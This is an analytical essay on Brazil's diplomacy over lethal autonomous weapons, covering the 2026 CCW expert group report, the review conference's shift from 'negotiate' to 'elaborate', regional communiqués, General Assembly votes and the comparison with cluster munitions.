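The group adopted its report that Friday, 4 September. The report contains an agreed description of lethal autonomous weapons, which the United States praised as something the group had long failed to agree on. It also covers prohibitions, control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk, and accountability. The group recommended that the review conference endorse these elements and decide by consensus how to continue, but it did not recommend negotiations.

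Brazil gave its verdict the following week at a preparatory meeting for the review conference. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine transcript of that discussion, Brazil called the report "an important breakthrough" but identified three losses:

- The text no longer mentioned the need for weapons to be reliable and predictable, or for their use to be traceable.
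- The wording of the prohibitions had become less clear.
- The text did not recognise that existing law already prohibits weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate or limit.

These losses matter in practice, for example with an anti-radar munition that circles over a search area until it detects a matching signal. The munition is predictable if its crew can tell beforehand what kinds of object might trigger it, and reliable if it behaves as expected every time. It is traceable if an investigator can later establish which signal it followed and who authorised the launch. Without records of this, it is hard to hold anyone accountable.

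Brazil may have exaggerated slightly when it said that all previous versions had contained this language, given what participants noticed in January. Some of the substance also survived, since the Dutch chair told the same meeting that the risk measures depended on people being able to understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects. Leaving a prohibition out of a non-binding report does not repeal it. The risk is that negotiators who start from this text will have to restore the prohibition over the objections of the states that removed it.

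The text could also allow the distant kind of control that Brazil once rejected. Italy, which welcomed the report, explained that people could exercise judgement and control directly or indirectly. Indirect control might include that of a commander who has no link to the munition. Brazil did not mention this point but praised the report for making control and human judgement central.

Other supporters of a treaty also had mixed reactions. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute, and Mexico regretted the absence of stronger provisions on bias and accountability. Both still wanted to use the report as the basis for negotiations, as did Brazil, which called it "a firm foundation".

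### The argument over what should come next

Brazil was more demanding about the group's future than about its report. It told the preparatory meeting that merely continuing the existing mandate was "not an acceptable outcome". Brazil said that if the conference extended the group, it should give the group a clear mandate to negotiate, and that the result should be a "legally binding new protocol". Brazil had left the word "protocol" out of its calls for an instrument in late 2025, so it was returning to an older, more specific demand.

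Russia and the United States resisted for somewhat different reasons. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. It accepted the need for human control but wanted each state to decide its form, and it wanted the group to remain a forum for discussions. The United States argued that the group needed more time. It proposed a mandate of several years, with subgroups on legal and technical questions and voluntary exchanges about national practice.

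The American argument has some merit, but the remaining technical work does not have to come before negotiations. States had only just agreed on what they were discussing, and France, which was open to negotiations, also listed unfinished work on testing and on legal reviews of modified weapons. However, New Zealand wanted states to address the unresolved points while they negotiated, and Austria doubted that another round of deliberation would settle any of them. By then the group had spent 30 days in formal meetings over three years, and its sharpest disagreements were about what states were willing to accept.

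Singapore shared the hope for binding rules but warned that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most advanced autonomous weapons did not join. Brazil's preference for the CCW partly answers this concern because those states take part there, but they can also block a treaty there. Brazil acknowledged this tension when it said that the CCW offered the best path but that states could not postpone regulation indefinitely. It did not say what it would do if states kept postponing it.

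Panama suggested that the group meet for no more than five days if the conference only renewed the old mandate. It also proposed exploring Article 8, under which a majority can call a conference on a new protocol. Brazil did not take up either idea in its statement.

### Two timetables for a protocol

In October, Brazil joined Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in proposing a mandate to negotiate a protocol. Løvold (2026) described its terms in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, an article in a newsletter from the advocacy group Lex International. An expert group open to all parties would negotiate for 25 days over three sessions in 2027 and submit a draft protocol to that year's annual meeting. The proposal contained no prohibitions or restrictions of its own, and negotiators would build on the elements agreed in September.

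This was more ambitious than anything in the 2025 statement, since it named the treaty and set a deadline, but it had far fewer sponsors. Norway and Switzerland had helped Brazil draft the 2025 statement but were not among the seven sponsors. Switzerland may have been absent because its ambassador was about to preside over the conference.

Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee dealing with autonomous weapons, issued his own draft mandate on 23 October. It provided for 15 days of negotiations in 2027 and 15 in 2028, ending in a draft protocol, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). His plan had five more days of negotiations than the seven states' proposal but would take a year longer.

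An extra year gives governments time to consult their armed forces and makes it easier for small delegations to attend. It also gives opponents another year to delay, while more armies buy the weapons. The two plans still agreed on the essential points, as both would have launched negotiations on a protocol and set an end date. When the conference met, a clear majority backed the 2028 deadline, while about a dozen states supported finishing within one year.

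### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. The day before, Løvold (2026) reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that diplomats expected Russia to object to observers such as the European Union speaking. Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday, which disrupted the start of the five-day meeting.

Most of the bargaining took place behind closed doors. The most detailed account is by Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Lex International wanted a treaty, and parts of the account rest on what delegates said in the corridors, so it is better evidence for the successive drafts than for anyone's motives. The text changed as follows:

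1. By Thursday evening, the parties had put all the operative parts of the proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. Someone had proposed "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol".
2. On Friday afternoon, a new draft called for negotiations on a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing humanitarian law. Few delegates seemed to know what a framework protocol was, since the CCW is already a framework treaty.
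3. During the night, this became an ordinary protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol, and then the same instrument without the presumption.
4. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft said "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
5. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

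Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" in the two o'clock draft. Its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow allowing any negotiations. Løvold also blames the United States, saying both countries gradually weakened the text during the week, but attributes the last night's refusals to Russia alone. American resistance to a treaty is well documented, but it is less certain that the United States would have blocked the two o'clock draft by itself.

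The parties eventually agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. The conference's president, Julien Thoni, defended the wording as a compromise that was needed because some countries objected to "negotiate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could view it positively or negatively, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

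The change of verb may matter less than the attention it received suggests. The Geneva decision calls only for an instrument, so states could meet its terms with voluntary guidelines. In contrast, a Russian-sponsored resolution that the UN General Assembly adopted in 2019 set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a treaty. The Geneva decision also requires consensus, so Russia or the United States can prevent the instrument from becoming a protocol.

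The decision is still a small advance on earlier mandates. In 2022 the group had to elaborate "possible measures", and from 2024 it had to formulate elements of an instrument. It must now produce the instrument itself. A government that wants to take an optimistic view can point to that change and to the deadline.

### Brazil's part in the result

Brazil accepted a decision that included almost nothing it had asked for in September. The text contains no clear mandate to negotiate, no protocol and no commitment to binding rules. It is arguable whether the decision is also the "not acceptable" outcome Brazil had warned against, because the new mandate does more than continue the old one.

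Under the consensus rule, Brazil could have blocked the decision, just as Russia had blocked the stronger drafts. But that might have left the CCW with no mandate on autonomous weapons, a serious setback for a state that regarded the convention as the best route to a treaty. Russia would also have had little reason to concede more. Blocking the decision would have made sense mainly if Brazil had been ready to pursue a treaty elsewhere, as many campaigners wanted.

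Supporters of a treaty made most of the concessions that night, but the published accounts do not show which ones Brazil proposed, accepted reluctantly or opposed. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, spoke more openly about the slow pace of diplomacy than about the deal. ABC News quoted him as saying that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy" and that "diplomats are very slow."

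## Regional declarations and General Assembly votes

### The Belén Communiqué

On 23 and 24 February 2023, Costa Rica's government and FUNPADEM, a local non-governmental organisation, held a conference on autonomous weapons in La Ribera de Belén, near San José. It was the first meeting of one region's governments on the subject. Thirteen countries from outside the region, including Russia and the United States, sent observers.

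Bonnie Docherty and Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch analysed the resulting Belén Communiqué in Just Security's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*. The governments agreed to "collaborate to promote the urgent negotiation" of a legally binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations. They called it "paramount" to maintain meaningful human control, and invoked human rights law and the UN Charter as well as humanitarian law. The Geneva text of September 2026 is much narrower because it covers only humanitarian law. The communiqué also went further than a political declaration of non-binding guidelines that the United States had proposed a week earlier.

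However, a government can keep a promise to promote negotiations just by having its diplomats speak in favour of a treaty from time to time. The British campaign group Article 36, in *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* (2023), welcomed the communiqué but acknowledged that it set no specific roadmap. The governments also did not say where they wanted to negotiate. They recognised a need to address the subject in the CCW and in "other multilateral fora". Brazil, which wanted a protocol to the CCW, could endorse that wording, and so could Mexico and Trinidad and Tobago, which welcomed action at the General Assembly or the Human Rights Council.

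Scoop's *NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward* (2023) names 29 Latin American and Caribbean states that took part in the conference, including Brazil, but gives 33 as the number that issued the communiqué. The region has 33 independent states, so the higher figure seems to count all of them, including the four missing from the attendance list (Dominica, Grenada, Nicaragua, and Saint Kitts and Nevis). Docherty and Wareham wrote only of "over 30" states. If the figure of 33 is right, Brazil must be among the states that issued the communiqué.

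None of these accounts describes Brazil as playing a special part. Costa Rica led the conference, and Brazil would have stood out in its region if it had refused to endorse the result. The timing of the endorsement is more informative, because Brazil was then chairing the expert group, which was due to meet in Geneva in March, and had kept its name off every working paper there in 2022. It evidently thought that a chair could join a regional call for a treaty. This supports the view that Brazil stayed silent in Geneva because it was cautious about its role as chair, not because it had doubts about a treaty.

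### The Ibero-American communiqué and the Secretary-General's report

On 25 March 2023, the Ibero-American summit issued a communiqué on autonomous weapons that repeated the Belén call for a binding instrument. The summit brings together heads of state and government from the Spanish- and Portuguese-speaking countries of Latin America and from Spain, Portugal and Andorra, so the text had the support of two NATO members.

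In 2024, Brazil and the 21 other participants sent this communiqué to the UN Secretary-General, who was collecting governments' views for a report. The UN's published list of replies shows that this was Brazil's only contribution, while 14 of the others also replied separately or joined another group's reply.

This is surprising for a government that had written its own definitions in 2020 and had just chaired the expert group for two years. But the printed report includes only views that arrived by 25 May 2024, and the UN's disarmament office posts later ones on its website. Brazil also submitted a paper to the expert group that year, so it seems to have focused on Geneva and relied on a year-old regional text in New York. The report also did not list Brazil among the states associated with the summary of Austria's April 2024 conference in Vienna, though that list shows only the states that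 had joined when it was compiled.

Brazil was more active in the General Assembly's consultations in New York in May 2025. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists Brazil as a speaker after the briefing by the expert group's chair and in the sessions on security and ethics, but not in the session on regional conferences, where Costa Rica and Chile spoke.

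### Four General Assembly drafts

Austria has led a series of General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons since 2023. The table lists the votes for, against and abstaining, in that order.

| Year and draft | Main request | First Committee | Full Assembly | Brazil's vote | Brazil as sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, L.56 (Resolution 78/241) | A report by the Secretary-General on the views of governments and others | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | For | Probably not |
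| 2024, L.77 (Resolution 79/62) | Consultations in New York in 2025, open to all states | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | For | Yes |
| 2025, L.41 (Resolution 80/57) | Work by CCW parties to complete the elements of an instrument, "with a view to future negotiations" | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Almost certainly for | Yes |
| 2026, L.37 | A move by the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" | 163–5–9 | Expected in December | Probably for | Unconfirmed |

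Sources conflict over whether Brazil sponsored the 2023 draft. Kmentt (2026), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium*, names Brazil among the ten countries that tabled it with Austria. As Austria's ambassador in Geneva, Kmentt is well placed to know. But Brazil delivered an explanation of vote, and the Assembly's rules of procedure do not allow proposers to explain their votes on their own texts. Brazil may have belonged to the informal group that prepared the draft but not formally sponsored it.

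The record is clear for 2024 and 2025. The United Nations lists Brazil among the 16 original sponsors of the 2024 draft. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) names every state that opposed the resolution or abstained, and Brazil is not among them. In 2025 Brazil sponsored the draft again and publicly invited other delegations to support it.

Brazil's vote in 2026 is less certain. Løvold reports that Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against the draft on 29 October, but does not name the nine states that abstained. An abstention would have been strange, because earlier that month Brazil had proposed a mandate to negotiate a protocol by the end of 2027.

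Changes in the vote totals are weak evidence of changes in opinion. Human Rights Watch called the 166 votes of December 2024 a record, 14 more than the year before. However, the 2023 resolution had received 164 votes in committee and only 152 in the full Assembly seven weeks later. Attendance explains much of this variation. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, a forum post, attributes the rise from 161 votes in committee to 166 in the Assembly in late 2024 to Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada, which added their votes after the committee stage.

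A state can also vote yes without wanting a treaty. At least 33 of the 163 yes votes in October 2026 came from states outside the 130 that Stop Killer Robots had counted as supporters of a binding instrument. The wording makes this easy. In the 2025 draft published by the United Nations, states called for "an instrument" without requiring it to be binding, and stressed "the role of humans in the use of force" instead of meaningful human control. They mentioned a legally binding instrument only when noting the Secretary-General's calls for one.

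Brazil's sponsorship is stronger evidence of its position than its votes, since most states vote for these drafts but few sponsor them. However, sponsorship did not require Brazil to give up its preference for the CCW. In 2023 and 2024, the Assembly widened the discussion without starting its own treaty talks, and in 2025 it shifted the focus back to the CCW talks in Geneva. Stop Killer Robots had urged states that year to meet again in New York and to set the goal of negotiating a treaty in 2026, but the draft Brazil sponsored provided for no new consultations and set no date for negotiations.

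### Brazil's 2023 explanation of vote

In October 2023, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross jointly called for new international law, and the Secretary-General wanted states to conclude a treaty by 2026. According to Stop Killer Robots, the draft resolution that the First Committee approved on 1 November did not call for negotiations. Even so, Brazil attached an understanding to its support.

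Brazil said it had voted for the draft because the expert group "might benefit from fresher views coming from a wider audience", presenting the New York discussion as a way to help the Geneva talks. It also argued that the expert group was more open than its name suggested, because observer states, the ICRC and non-governmental organisations participated actively. That is a fair answer to critics who think the group consists of a few specialists. However, this openness does not help states that lack the staff to attend, and observers have no say in the parties' decisions.

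Brazil then described two groups of states without placing itself in either. States that expected innovation to outpace diplomacy wanted "a more direct route towards a legally binding instrument", while those with ambitions to develop the weapons wanted to understand them better before accepting limits. Brazil had made the first group's argument in 2020. It was probably neutral in 2023 because it had just finished chairing the expert group. It praised the group's agreement on a framework of prohibitions and regulations as "not a minor achievement".

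Brazil advised states to wait for the CCW's annual meeting later that month before deciding what to do next. Eight months earlier, it had joined the region's call for "urgent negotiation". Waiting a few weeks was hardly a retreat from that call, but by deferring to the CCW, Brazil accepted in advance a timetable that had to suit every party, including those that wanted no treaty. The parties went on to give the expert group until 2026 to formulate elements of an instrument, without settling what kind of instrument it would be.

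Brazil was more direct in October 2025, when it told the First Committee that the rolling text was a sufficient basis for starting negotiations, but it still asked delegations to support both the resolution and the expert group. In both years, Brazil treated the Assembly as a way to put pressure on Geneva and bring in new views, and did not ask the Assembly to take over.

### The comparison with cluster munitions

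Brazil had already faced a choice between the CCW and a separate process when states addressed cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area. Bomblets that fail to explode can kill civilians years later. The Oslo Process produced a ban outside the CCW in 2008. Brazil did not take part in that process, and it explained its objections when it abstained on the 2023 resolution about the ban.

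Brazil objected that a "parallel negotiating process" weakened the CCW and did not lead to balanced, non-discriminatory agreements. It also argued that the ban contains "serious loopholes". States may indefinitely keep some munitions with technologically sophisticated mechanisms, which only a few countries with advanced defence industries make. Brazil also criticised Article 21, which allows treaty members to join military operations with non-members that might use cluster munitions.

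Some of the submunitions permitted under the loophole for advanced munitions use their own sensors to find and strike vehicles, so they would probably count as autonomous weapons under the short definition that Brazil recommended in 2020. Brazil's complaint about the loophole also fits its later worry about a treaty that divides "haves" from "have nots". For example, a treaty on autonomous weapons that allowed attacks only with a data link that an enemy could not jam might protect civilians, but it would also favour the few countries whose companies can build such a link.

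But this is an objection to a treaty's content, not to where states negotiate it. Advanced producers would have at least as much influence in the CCW, where each of them can block a text. Only Brazil's first objection is really about the forum, and the outcome has weakened it. Løvold points out that the CCW's most recent protocol dates from 2003. The protocol on cluster munitions that Brazil supported was therefore never adopted, while the Oslo treaty was. Brazil stressed that it had never used cluster munitions, but Brazilian companies had made and exported them, so it also had an industrial interest in the gradual phase-out it favoured.

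Brazil has supported some treaties that the main military powers boycott. It helped lead the General Assembly process that produced the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, and it signed the treaty on the day it opened for signature. It also belongs to the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which was also negotiated outside the CCW, and told the First Committee in 2025 that it was worried about the erosion of that ban.

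The nuclear case was easier for Brazil because it had given up the option of nuclear weapons long before and there was no CCW process to protect. The present case is more like cluster munitions on both points, since Brazil has a defence industry that might build autonomous weapons and has spent years on the talks in Geneva. The precedents suggest that Brazil would be reluctant to leave the CCW but would not refuse on principle.

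### Whether to negotiate outside the CCW

The argument for leaving the expert group is partly about speed. Docherty and Wareham called the group a "convenient talk shop" in 2023, and wrote that like-minded states that decided by vote had negotiated strong treaties elsewhere in 15 months or less. Those states could organise their own process, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions, or start one through the General Assembly, as they did for nuclear weapons.

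Of the General Assembly's 193 members, at least 65 do not belong to the CCW, including several Caribbean states that took part in the Belén conference. Kmentt expects autonomous weapons to be cheap and to spread easily, so countries that will never develop them may still have to face them. Kmentt also argues that by focusing on humanitarian law, the expert group neglects human rights, international criminal law, proliferation and the risk of escalation. For example, a police force could use an autonomous weapon against a crowd in peacetime, when the law of armed conflict does not apply. But Kmentt wants the Assembly to work alongside the CCW, and in April 2026 still hoped that negotiations would start in Geneva.

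The case for staying is that a treaty binds only the states that join it. If a hundred countries adopted strict rules and Russia, the United States and Israel stayed out, the rules would mostly restrict armies that have few of the weapons. Supporters of separate treaties reply that a ban can stigmatise a weapon even for states that don't join. This may work less well for autonomous weapons than it did for landmines, which anyone can recognise. The same drone can be remotely piloted one day and autonomous the next, so a government could more easily deny having used it autonomously.

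Negotiating within the CCW keeps the military powers involved but does not guarantee that they will join a new protocol, because protocols are optional even for parties to the CCW. It also gives them influence over the text whether or not they later accept it, and in September 2026 they used that influence to remove parts of it. The argument for the CCW therefore depends on the hope that states are more likely to join a treaty they helped to write. The United States' record offers some support for this, since it has joined all five existing protocols but neither the landmine treaty nor the cluster munitions treaty. That hope matters less the longer the Geneva talks go without producing a sixth protocol. Belgium warned in October 2026 that failure to adopt a treaty mandate "would significantly weaken" confidence in the CCW.

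Article 8 of the CCW offers a route between the two, allowing a majority of at least 65 parties to bring about a conference on a new protocol. Stop Killer Robots explains that the process begins with a written proposal to the UN Secretary-General and that any state may attend the conference, including those outside the CCW. No single state can prevent this first step. The route seems to suit Brazil, since it would lead to a CCW protocol without the parallel process that Brazil objected to over cluster munitions. The military powers could take part, as could the Caribbean states that the expert group leaves out.

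Opening negotiations by majority vote, over Russian and US objections, would be risky. Seventy parties had said by September 2026 that they were ready to negotiate, but some may have meant only negotiations that Russia and the United States had accepted. If just six of the seventy declined to override those objections, and no others replaced them, there would be no majority. A conference might still have to adopt the protocol by consensus, in which case the same opponents could attend and block it. The new Geneva mandate makes a majority harder to assemble before 2028, because cautious governments can now argue that the expert group should finish its work first.
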